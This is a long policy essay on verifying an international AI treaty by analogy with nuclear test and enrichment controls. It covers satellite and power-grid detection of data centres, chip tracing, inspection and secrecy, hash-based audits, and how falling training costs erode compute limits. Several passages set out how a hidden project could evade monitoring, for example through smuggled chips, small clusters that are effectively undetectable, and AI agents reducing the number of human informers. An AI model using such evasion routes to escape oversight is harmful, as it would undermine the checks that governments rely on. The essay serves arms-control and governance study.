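In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the Americans asked for seven. The two governments also disagreed about procedures and treaty language. Each government based its number on how much uncertainty it would accept, rather than on a seismologist's calculation, and the Soviet Union also had to consider what foreign visitors might learn.

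In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect the other's tests from outside. The treaty left out underground tests, which required inspectors to detect, because the United States and the Soviet Union had not resolved their disagreement over inspections. The United States conducted about twice as many tests after the treaty as before it, all of them underground. An AI treaty that covered only what outsiders can see might similarly push developers from giant training runs towards research on methods.

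Better instruments would not necessarily have settled the argument. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which describes how politicians used real scientific doubts. In principle a country could muffle an underground explosion, but nobody was sure how practical this was. Opponents of a full ban assumed the worst case and said any remaining doubt was unacceptable. Supporters stressed how hard such a test would be to carry out and how much a country would lose if caught.

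Daley expects the same dispute over AI. Negotiators would have to decide what size of undeclared training run inspectors must be able to detect, how reliably, and how soon. Anyone who wanted to block a treaty could keep raising the standard. Joint technical work might help. An international group of scientists spent two decades testing methods that the 1996 treaty later adopted, though Daley admits that an AI treaty could not wait that long.

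### Enrichment is a closer match than testing

Even a perfect test detector would have missed several nuclear weapons programs. A test comes late, after a country has produced uranium or plutonium and built a device. Some countries have skipped it. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having tested the design. South Africa built six bombs without a confirmed test. Most experts believe Israel has dozens of warheads, but it has no confirmed tests.

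AI training is more like uranium enrichment than a nuclear test. Training and enrichment both happen indoors over weeks or months, before anyone uses the product. The developer of a dangerous model would not need anything like a nuclear test, since its staff could try the model on the company's own computers.

Uranium enrichment is hard to detect. A centrifuge plant that could make enough enriched uranium for one bomb a year might use about 100 kilowatts of electricity, less than a large supermarket. An Iranian opposition group revealed the plant at Natanz in 2002, and in 2010 North Korea surprised visiting American scientists by showing them a finished enrichment plant. Inspectors can also visit a country regularly and miss the buildings it has not declared, as happened in Iraq.

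A large AI data centre is conspicuous by this standard, because it uses hundreds or thousands of times as much power. But uranium leaves particles on surfaces, and inspectors can wipe those surfaces with a cloth and have a laboratory measure how highly enriched the uranium was, even long afterwards, whereas a chip that has just finished a forbidden training run is physically much the same as one that has been answering customers' questions.

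### What a large data centre shows

AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a large data centre needs a lot of cooling equipment, much of it outdoors. According to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, this equipment is a key reason such sites can be found. Epoch AI combines satellite images with building permits and company documents to estimate how much power a site uses and how many chips it holds.

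Outsiders can see a data center being built months before it starts operating. In October 2025, Epoch AI could see workers fitting fans to the cooling towers of a third building at one site. It estimated that the building had started operating by the end of June 2026, raising the site's capacity from 88,000 to 199,000 H100-equivalents. The largest known site by power, at New Carlisle in Indiana, uses more than 1,000 megawatts, according to Epoch AI. The largest by computing capacity, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

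Smaller sites are much harder to pick out. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how the visible signs change with a site's size.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling | Visibility from above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Unusual for a building of its size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Hard to distinguish |
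| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | No distinctive sign |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that data centres above about 10 megawatts are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them, and that smaller ones are much harder to detect. The 10-megawatt figure comes from one study, in which a computer program sorting satellite images recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better. If the owner is trying to hide the site, they cannot rule out a secret facility with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips.

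Inspectors could also start by tracing the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend this because so few companies make AI chips. Epoch AI data reported by Koopmanschap and Barten support the approach. Epoch had matched only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a building, but it had traced 15.7 million to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

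Sales records are reliable only if buyers are honest. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's AI compute. A treaty might work better than export controls because China would help count the chips, but the count would have to begin with hundreds of thousands already hidden from American officials.

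The AI Futures Project has tried to estimate how many AI chips a country could hide. Its Plan A, published in July 2026, describes a deal in which the United States and China put their chips in data centres that both can inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports that the project thinks the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. A reader comment on the project's post *Additional research for Plan A* quotes a passage estimating that, if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without leaving the United States unambiguous evidence. The middle estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone finds the chips later.

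That is more than Colossus 2 has today. If the chips could work as one cluster at 40% of full speed, they would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in about two days. The number of chips is so large partly because the scenario is set late in the decade, when the world has far more of them. For the same reason, the project's forecasters expect a hidden effort to fall well behind the declared ones, and they think it would need more than a decade to reach runaway self-improvement. They say they are very uncertain and that team members had different intuitions.

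### Looking for chips on the power grid

A government searching its own territory can also monitor electricity use. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100s, the most that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unregistered, use about 26 kilowatts with their cooling, or about as much as 20 American households. The chips also run day and night, whereas most businesses use far less power after closing time. About 943,000 commercial buildings in the United States use more than 25 kilowatts on average, but in a sample of buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, fewer than 1% had such a steady load.

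Electricity companies already search for hidden users by comparing the power flowing into a line with the power customers are recorded as using. A gap larger than the small losses expected on the line suggests an unrecorded user. By the early 2010s, illegal cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year at some 4,000 sites. Each site drew about 24 kilowatts on average, close to the load of 16 chips. The main utility compared readings from about 9,000 devices, traced the gaps and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

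Grid records cannot settle every case, so inspectors would also have to visit buildings. Parshall finds that in many scenarios they would make about as many visits as American workplace-safety inspectors make each year, roughly 30,000. The system's design target is to find a secret project within two years, but nobody has tested how quickly it would work.

Even if the method works as well as Parshall hopes, it requires a government that wants to find the chips. Seismic waves from a nuclear test cross borders, but electricity readings stay with the utility, and a government running a secret project would not share them with a rival. The rival would have to rely on satellites and spies to find the project.

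Detection is also harder when a ban covers smaller runs. Parshall estimates that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP within two years would take about 20,000 H100s and 32 megawatts, enough for satellites to detect. The draft treaty bans runs a thousand times smaller, which would proportionally need about 20 chips.

### The same building, different work

Finding a data centre does not reveal what it is for. Epoch AI has said that even after a perfect analysis of a site, it may be "in the dark about who uses it", as 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports. AI companies rent computing capacity from firms such as Oracle and Amazon, sometimes under secret contracts.

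Power use gives a partial clue. During training, thousands of chips calculate for a moment and then exchange results, all at the same time, so the building's electricity demand rises and falls in a regular rhythm. When a model is serving customers, demand depends on how many people are using it. Parshall cites work by Kimpson and colleagues, who could tell training from ordinary use by this rhythm.

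But many proposals would permit some training, and a permitted run can have the same rhythm as a forbidden one. Most versions of a halt would also let people keep using existing models, and a model designing a better training method produces text in much the same way as one helping a student with homework. To tell them apart, somebody has to inspect the work itself or reliable records of it.

Small experiments are even harder to detect. Barnett found that about half of a set of important training methods came from experiments that could have run on eight H100s. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, calls clusters of this size "effectively undetectable" and knows of no method that could reliably find all of them. Parshall thinks a utility could find 16 chips, but that claim is about machines that run continuously for months, and an experiment may take only a few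 hours. Many laboratories and companies also have a legitimate reason to own eight chips.

Researchers leave more traces when they test whether a finding also works on large models. Scher cites evidence that the benefit of several of the most important methods depends on the size of the training run. A researcher working in secret might therefore develop a promising idea unnoticed, but would need a much larger and more visible cluster to test whether it improves a frontier model.

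### What inspectors learn besides whether the rules are kept

Inspectors can see more if they go inside a facility, but its owner may have good reasons to keep them out. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is why arms control is so rare. A government needs to see enough to be sure that its rival is complying, but the same access may reveal the rival's weaknesses, which would be useful in a war. If one side needs to see more than the other can safely show, they cannot agree, even if both would prefer limits.

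In later work, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that this gap is wider for some technologies than others, depending on how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use and how closely the technology is tied to ordinary industry. Missile silos are large, fixed and have only one use, so an outsider can count them in satellite images without learning much else. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Inspectors have to examine it closely to know which, and may learn a company's trade secrets in the process.

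Daley places AI data centres between these two cases. Like silos, they are large, fixed industrial installations. But the same chips may serve commercial customers, permitted research, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. To check that a training run stayed below a limit, an inspector might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. The answers would also show how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do military work and how a leading laboratory trains its models.

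Better analysis does not necessarily help, because software that can spot a forbidden run in a stream of records can also extract secrets from it. Next year's software may also extract more from records that look harmless today. Daley describes a cycle in which fear of spying leads a government to hand over less information, its rival becomes less certain and asks for more access, and the fear of spying grows. The proposed remedy, which Daley calls filterability, is to separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected side check what inspectors collected and kept. Daley does not claim that anyone knows how to do this against a hostile state.

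*An international AI slowdown is ready whenever politicians*, an essay from August 2026, argues that people worry too much about secrecy. It proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's AI companies, with permission to read internal messages, code and records of what the chips have done. Most AI companies already keep such records, so the system would need no new technology. The essay also argues that the companies have few secrets left, because staff move to competitors, and foreign governments can bribe employees or hack in. Inspectors would learn little beyond what their governments could already steal.

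This is a fair point about the training methods of commercial laboratories, but it is weaker for the military and intelligence work that concerns Daley. A reader of the essay objected that governments would keep inspectors out of classified sites. One reply was that refusing inspection could itself justify punishment or sabotage, as with a nuclear plant that shuts out the IAEA. That threat might deter a small country, but it is a dangerous way to enforce an agreement between the United States and China. The US government is already nervous about much more limited Chinese access. The Commerce Department drafted a rule restricting the sale of Chinese equipment to American data centres, although Lawfare reports that the Trump administration shelved it in early 2026 to avoid antagonising Beijing.

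### Twenty-eight ways to check on research

Scher's June 2026 paper is about how governments could enforce a ban on some kinds of AI research when the equipment reveals so little. It lists 28 possible measures in four groups but does not specify which research to ban.

| Target | Measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Rewards for whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants |
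| Declared organisations and researchers | 12 | Resident auditors, automated review of code, advance review of research plans |
| Chips in known places | 5 | Review of training code, monitoring of models' work, lists of approved models |
| The spread of dangerous tools | 3 | Keeping research-capable models and unpublished methods from spreading |

Five of the 28, including all three in the last group, are not really checks. They make violations less likely instead of revealing them.

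Many of the measures concern people, because few people can do this work. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier AI. The count would range from thousands, if it included only the technical staff of the leading companies, to tens of millions, if it included all the world's software engineers and AI chip workers. Scher also guesses that criminal penalties would cut effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative.

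Any member of a secret project's staff could expose it, so the risk grows with the size of the staff. If 200 people know about the project and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 87%. With 20 people, it is 18%. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about projects spread over many places, which would probably involve many accomplices. Governments have experience in encouraging informers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

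These methods become less useful as AI takes over the research. A project that needs 20 people instead of 200 has far fewer potential informers, and nobody can interview a copy of a model they do not know exists. But Scher notes that people would have fewer legal and moral objections to constant surveillance of AI systems than of human researchers.

Whistleblower programs, interviews, ordinary intelligence work and signed statements from employees could all start soon. Resident auditors have a precedent in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Most checks on chips are not ready. Developers can already scan their own models' conversations for misuse, but they cannot yet prove to a foreign inspector that they are scanning everything. Inspectors also cannot reliably confirm which data went into a model or prove that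 a model is incapable of doing AI research. Lie detectors, which have also been proposed, have never been shown to be dependable for screening.

Scher warns that governments could use some of the measures for detecting secret AI work for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. These measures include monitoring software on researchers' computers, review of papers before publication and sting operations against people who might join a secret project.

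### Can a data centre prove what it has run?

*Verification for International AI Governance*, published in July 2025 by Harack, Trager and colleagues in a group based at Oxford, makes the strongest case that governments could check large-scale AI work. It concludes that nobody could yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but that about five years of serious effort would make it possible. It deliberately assumes difficult conditions, in which developers could train large models across many small sites, methods would improve quickly, and an agreement would have to cover secret military work.

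Their solution is a way to keep records that reveal nothing until someone has to check them. It relies on a hash, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. A change to a single letter in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can in practice work back from the string to the file or make a second file that matches it. The check would have four steps:

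1. While the data centre works, it gives inspectors a hash of each piece of code and data.
2. Later, the inspectors choose some of the hashes and ask for the files behind them.
3. The owner sends those files to a neutral data centre, which both governments have built and guard together.
4. Computers there confirm that the files match the hashes, test whether the work was allowed, and report only the result.

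Inspectors would not have to check every job. If 1% of recorded jobs broke the rules and the test never missed a violation, checking 300 recorded jobs at random would catch at least one violation about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

The inspectors would still have to trust that the hashes cover all the work. Some current AI chips have a security feature, confidential computing, that could produce the hashes inside the chip. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough to withstand a determined government. The other option is to put recording devices on the data centre's network cables. Harack and colleagues think engineers might build such devices in as little as several months, because they are much simpler than AI chips and both sides could inspect them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) develops this idea, with a recorder on every cable that carries information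 in or out of the cluster.

Estimates of how long the monitoring technology will take vary. Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures Project expects the technology for Plan A to take one or two years. In the meantime, human inspectors could do some of the monitoring. MIRI points out that they could count chips and install cameras almost immediately if governments let them in.

The Oxford proposal and Scher's paper conflict less than they seem to, and Scher is one of the Oxford report's 27 authors. Harack and colleagues show how the operators of a known data centre might prove that they obeyed the rules. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest challenge, and no record-keeping system can cover a building that inspectors have not found. The danger grows if AI can do the research before a treaty takes effect, because a hidden project would then need chips but hardly any people.

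## How fast is AI work getting cheaper, and what does that do to a ban?

Training methods keep improving, so a hidden project needs fewer chips each year to reach the same result. A treaty limit therefore weakens over time even if everyone obeys it. People arguing about how quickly this happens often treat the price of using AI as the price of building it, which follows quite a different trend.

### Four costs

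The best-measured cost is the cost of running a model. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on a PhD-level science test for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. Across the five tests, the price fell about 13-fold a year. It fell fastest just after a model first reached a score, at about 75-fold a year. Two years later, it was falling 4.7-fold a year.

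Roodman and Bye suspect that companies charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. If so, part of the fall in prices comes from shrinking profit margins, and we can learn little about computation from that part. One reader also pointed out that investors have been covering AI companies' losses, which keeps prices down. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports a slower decline of 5-fold to 10-fold a year. Even that is fast enough to matter for a halt, because most proposals let people keep using existing models. If an attempt at a problem costs a hundredth as much, a user can make a hundred times as many attempts for the same money.

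Training a model to a level that someone has already reached is also getting cheaper because of algorithmic progress, which most researchers take to include better training data. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter collects estimates of how fast the required compute falls, and their central values range from 3-fold to 20-fold a year. Its author guesses 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. Compute is getting cheaper too, but much more slowly. Roodman and Bye find that the price of running AI falls six times as fast as the price of compute, which implies that the price of compute falls about 1.5-fold a year.

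The newest frontier models, by contrast, are getting more expensive. The leading companies seldom disclose the cost of a single training run, so their total spending is the best available guide. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, though the money also pays for experiments and for serving customers. A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and another $0.9 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. One exception to the trend is GPT-5, which used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on the later training stages of a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*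 (2025).

As AI work gets cheaper, developers spend the savings on larger training runs. A small group therefore still can't afford to build the most advanced models, but it becomes able to afford models as advanced as last year's best.

The labour of research is the hardest cost to price. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October its agents finished, without human help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the share rose from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some used up to $23,000. So a given piece of research is probably getting cheaper, while the total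 bill for research goes up.

### How long a fixed limit lasts

Suppose a capability takes *C* operations to train today, and better methods divide that number by *k* every year. After *t* years it takes *C*/*k*ᵗ operations. It comes under a legal limit *L* when *C*/*k*ᵗ = *L*, which gives

*t* = ln(*C*/*L*) / ln(*k*)

A model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, the size at which California's law begins to apply, is 100 times over the 10²⁴ FLOP limit on training runs in MIRI's draft treaty. If the compute needed to train an equally capable model falls by a factor of 3 each year, a developer could build one within the limit after about 4.2 years. If it falls by a factor of 10 each year, that would take 2 years.

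These values of *k* are only illustrations. The formula also shows that a stricter limit would add little time. Lowering the limit a hundredfold, to 10²² FLOP, would add only 4.2 years at *k* = 3 or 2 years at *k* = 10. Similarly, if a truly dangerous system needed 10²⁹ FLOP with today's methods, a thousand times more than in the example, it would still come under the 10²⁴ limit after about 10 years at *k* = 3 and 5 years at *k* = 10. Nobody knows the right value of *C* for such a system. The result depends heavily on *k*, but an error in *C* matters less than one might expect because the formula takes the logarithm of *C*.

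### Why the estimates disagree

Researchers usually estimate *k* by finding models that reached the same score at different dates and comparing the compute used to develop them. Good data points are scarce because companies often keep their compute secret and popular tests soon become too easy to be useful. The method can also produce absurd results. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and reached similar performance with about a fifth of the compute. If methods improved at that rate every month, the yearly factor would be 5¹², or about 244 million.

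That comparison actually shows that some companies have better methods than others. Many estimates ignore such differences, and the economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this could make them much too high or too low. The differences can be large. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* reports a more than tenfold gain in efficiency from the company's own methods. It also reports indications that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark were 2.5 and 3.3 times as efficient as the earlier Kimi K2. If a company keeps a method secret, a small group elsewhere can't use it until it leaks or someone rediscovers it.

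There is also reason to doubt that better algorithms could explain such fast progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If training had become 10 times more efficient each year, the total gain would have been about a million-fold, yet the two models have broadly similar designs.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues offer an explanation in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which the Epoch AI essay discusses. They compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run, from 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a total efficiency gain of more than 20,000-fold. Nearly all of that gain comes from the transformer itself and the discovery that developers had been making their models too large and training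 them on too little data.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the progress that looks like a steady stream of new discoveries comes from a few old ones that help more as developers use more compute. In their two measurements, each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the transformer's advantage by about 2.6. At that rate, a group confined to runs of 10²² FLOP would get only about a seventh of the advantage available at 10²⁴. A ban on large runs would therefore also slow algorithmic progress, even if nobody restricted research.

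Their evidence has a serious weakness, because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP and the figure for 10²³ depends on extending the trend by a factor of 100,000. They also relied on earlier papers to estimate the gains from better data, and left out the later stages of training. The essay's author accepts that scale matters but notes that models improved over the previous year with little growth in training compute, which better data seems to explain more easily.

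Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much better data and better recipes for building models had each improved training. They took one published recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on different pairings of the two. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The earliest collection was about nine billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users liked. By the end of the period, the collections were far larger, and other AI models had filtered them for usefulness.

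This is worse for a ban, because a small group can download a public collection of text and test a new filter on a small model. But Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which can train on a lot of poor text without harm. They also think the main value of better recipes was to make very large runs possible, which is of little use to anyone with only a few chips.

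The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. That rate applies to someone using public methods at small scale, and it is far below the essay's guess of 10-fold.

| Yearly factor *k* | Source | Years for 10²⁶ FLOP to become 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | Patel and Han, small models, public methods | 7.3 |
| 2.2 | Gundlach and colleagues, at 10²³ FLOP | 5.7 |
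| 3 | Lowest central estimates in the Epoch AI essay | 4.2 |
| 10 | The essay author's own guess | 2.0 |
| 20 | Scher's guess, the highest in the essay | 1.5 |

For a small group under a ban, the top rows are probably the better guide to pretraining. Some of the faster estimates include models trained on the output of larger ones, which helps a developer catch up with an existing model but not surpass it. But the top rows leave out the later stages of training, where single innovations have improved models as much as using 5 to 30 times the compute would. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards its successes, produced the reasoning models of late 2024 and 2025. A small group that found another method as good could make the limit ineffective years sooner.

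### What would keep getting cheaper during a halt?

All these rates come from years when thousands of people were openly trying to improve AI. A halt would change the rates, and how much would depend on what it stopped.

Chips that companies have already bought would keep working during a halt. Epoch AI estimates that AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026, so a halt that began a year later would start with a much larger stock. If the halt left chip factories alone, hardware would also keep getting cheaper. If prices fell 1.5-fold a year, the equivalent of sixteen H100s would drop from about $500,000 in 2025 to about $65,000 in 2030. Many small companies and some individuals could then afford the largest cluster that MIRI's draft allows without registration. The draft's restrictions on chip research would slow the price decline.

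Published research would also remain available. Nobody can withdraw the papers on Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and people could still combine published ideas that no one has yet tried together. The gains would be limited, because without new research people would eventually run out of useful combinations.

OpenAI's recent record suggests how large such a stored-up gain can be. In November the company published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models on a sample of its own code. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Ajeya Cotra and Jean-Stanislas Denain of METR calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. In natural logarithms, a fall of 0.156 means that the model gives the correct next token about 17% more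 probability on average, compared with 2% for a fall of 0.022. Standard scaling laws would have predicted a slowdown.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) proposes that the acceleration came from larger pretraining runs rather than from AI agents. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have used the chips it had accumulated for several larger runs in quick succession. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, which fits this account. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph may come from how OpenAI measured the loss, but doubts that it does.

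Two broader measures of capability don't show the sudden jump seen in pretraining. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026). The jump is therefore weak evidence that AI has already sped up the discovery of new methods.

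If gw is right, though, the episode shows the risk of a narrow ban. A cap on large training runs that left research alone would let improvements pile up, and the first developer to train a large model after the cap ended, or in breach of it, would benefit from all of them at once. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic has raised a similar concern about limits on pretraining, because laboratories could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

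A broader halt would also remove most of the researchers. Scher's guess about criminal penalties, at its milder end, is that they would cut research effort to a tenth. If progress were proportional to effort, a limit that would last two years at *k* = 10 would then last 20. This is too optimistic, because the remaining researchers would choose the most promising ideas and would have AI agents to help them. But broad bans still look better than narrow ones on this arithmetic, since even halving the speed of progress would double the life of the limit.

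### Agents in place of researchers

If those agents completed 46% of a project's tasks without using any of the staff's time, and all the tasks were equal in size, the same staff could do at most 1/(1 − 0.46), or about 1.9, times as much work. For 20 researchers to do the work of 200, agents would have to complete 90% of the tasks.

OpenAI's agents are close to that in some jobs but far from it in others. They succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, which would let one person watch nearly five times as many. They succeed 25% of the time at writing the code that runs models for users, which would let a programmer do about a third more of that work. A small team still has to do the jobs that agents do badly, and choosing what to investigate may be one of them. OpenAI wrote in an earlier report from September, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), that people still set its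 research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

The same report announced that OpenAI had built what it calls an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The effect of a halt therefore depends heavily on when it begins. If it began in 2027 and held, agents might stay roughly as good as they were, though they would probably get cheaper to run. If it began in 2029, every secret project might be able to run as many competent AI researchers as its chips could support.

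In that case *k* might not stay constant. According to the Epoch AI essay, if efficiency more than doubles each time the total amount of research ever done doubles, agents that improve their own methods can make each round of progress faster than the last. Published estimates fall both above and below that threshold. The essay expects a shortage of compute to hinder progress, since many ideas that work on small models fail on large ones, but still gives about a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold efficiency gain within a year once AI research is automated. At that speed, the hundredfold gap between 10²⁶ and 10²⁴ FLOP would close in about five months.

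Such an explosion would be much less likely in a secret project with a few hundred chips, because the compute shortage that might prevent one at OpenAI would be far worse there. The possibility of an explosion is a stronger argument against a ban that lets large companies keep running research agents in their existing data centres.

### The centrifuge

Uranium enrichment also came to need much less electricity. The first large American plants pumped uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers and used about 2,500 kilowatt-hours for each standard unit of enrichment work. A modern centrifuge, which spins the gas so that the heavier kind of uranium drifts outwards, uses about 50. If this 50-fold saving had come evenly over the 30 years between the first big plant in 1945 and the commercial centrifuge plants of the 1970s, *k* would have been about 1.14.

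The centrifuge helped nuclear weapons spread. The engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, which used them to enrich uranium for its bombs, and his smuggling network later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. Centrifuge plants were also smaller and easier to hide than earlier enrichment plants. But enriching uranium still required the resources of a government, and even that wasn't always enough. Libya bought parts for thousands of centrifuges but gave up its program in 2003 without having a working plant. Aum Shinrikyo, a rich Japanese sect that wanted weapons of mass destruction, bought a sheep station in Western Australia in 1993, reportedly to look for uranium, but it ended up using nerve gas when it attacked the Tokyo subway.

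The centrifuge made enrichment work cheaper but didn't reduce the amount needed for a bomb. Even a country with the best centrifuges has to process tonnes of natural uranium for each bomb. Cheaper chips similarly lower the cost of computation without reducing how much an AI system needs, and they have improved at a fairly manageable rate. Algorithmic progress does reduce the amount needed, and it has no real nuclear counterpart. For there to be one, physicists would have to keep discovering how to make the same bomb with a half, a third or a tenth as much uranium as the year before.

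To train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, a developer needs about 29,000 H100s running at 40% of full speed, which would cost roughly $900 million at 2025 prices. Only a government or a very rich company could pay for that. Training with 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 290 chips and $9 million, and 10²² FLOP takes three chips. At the rates in the table, a small company could afford work that now needs a state-sized budget in 18 months to seven years, or sooner if chips also got cheaper.

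The small company would still need skilled staff and good data, and it would only have matched a model that already existed when the ban began. Whether that is dangerous depends on the model. If the models of 2026 are tolerably safe and the danger lies several generations later, a small group would need much longer to build a dangerous model under the ban.

### Buying time

Many supporters of a ban accept that it can't last forever. They want to give researchers time to learn how to control advanced AI and governments time to prepare. Even Amodei, who opposes a halt, sees great value in an extra year or two. By that standard, a two-year limit would be valuable and a seven-year one would be a great success. The falling cost of training is therefore a good argument against a permanent ban that relies on a fixed limit, but a poor one against a pause with a plan for using the time.

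Governments could also lower the limit as methods improve. To keep the same capability out of reach, they would have to divide the limit by *k* every year. At *k* = 3, a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to 10²² after about four years and to 10²⁰ after about eight. At *k* = 10, it would have to reach those levels after two and four years. A single H100 at 40% of full speed can perform 10²⁰ operations in about three days, so at that limit inspectors would have to worry about anyone who owned one modern AI chip. Lowering the limit would keep the ban effective for several more years, but governments would have to regulate more and more ordinary users.

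Regulators would also have to know how fast to lower the limit. Experts disagree about *k* by a factor of ten even now, when much of the research is public. Under a halt, the fastest progress might happen in secret, and officials might not learn that their limit was too high until someone trained a dangerous model below it.

A limit on what training achieves, rather than on how much compute it uses, would not weaken as training methods became more efficient. Pachocki has proposed something similar, based on pretraining loss. Each laboratory would commit to stopping at an agreed level until it reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. A more efficient method would get a developer to that level sooner but would not let it go further.

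Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, welcomed the idea and published the company's loss figures in December. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) warns that a limit based on loss has drawbacks. Loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, which can be large. Lorica gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Mowshowitz adds that loss depends on the data and on how a model splits text into tokens, which makes it hard to compare companies. A company can at least measure the loss of its own models and show the results to an inspector, but governments would still have to count chips to detect secret projects.

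## What changes once capable models can be downloaded?

A secret project would not have to train a model from scratch, because several companies publish the weights of models that are only a few months behind the best closed ones. If governments halted AI research tomorrow, people would still have very capable models on their computers, and nobody could compile a full list of who has them.

### What a copy allows

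A customer of a closed model sends text to the developer's computers and gets text back. The developer can keep records, screen requests, ban the customer, repair weak safeguards or withdraw the model. A developer that releases a model's weights permanently loses these options, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a report from the British government's AI Security Institute.

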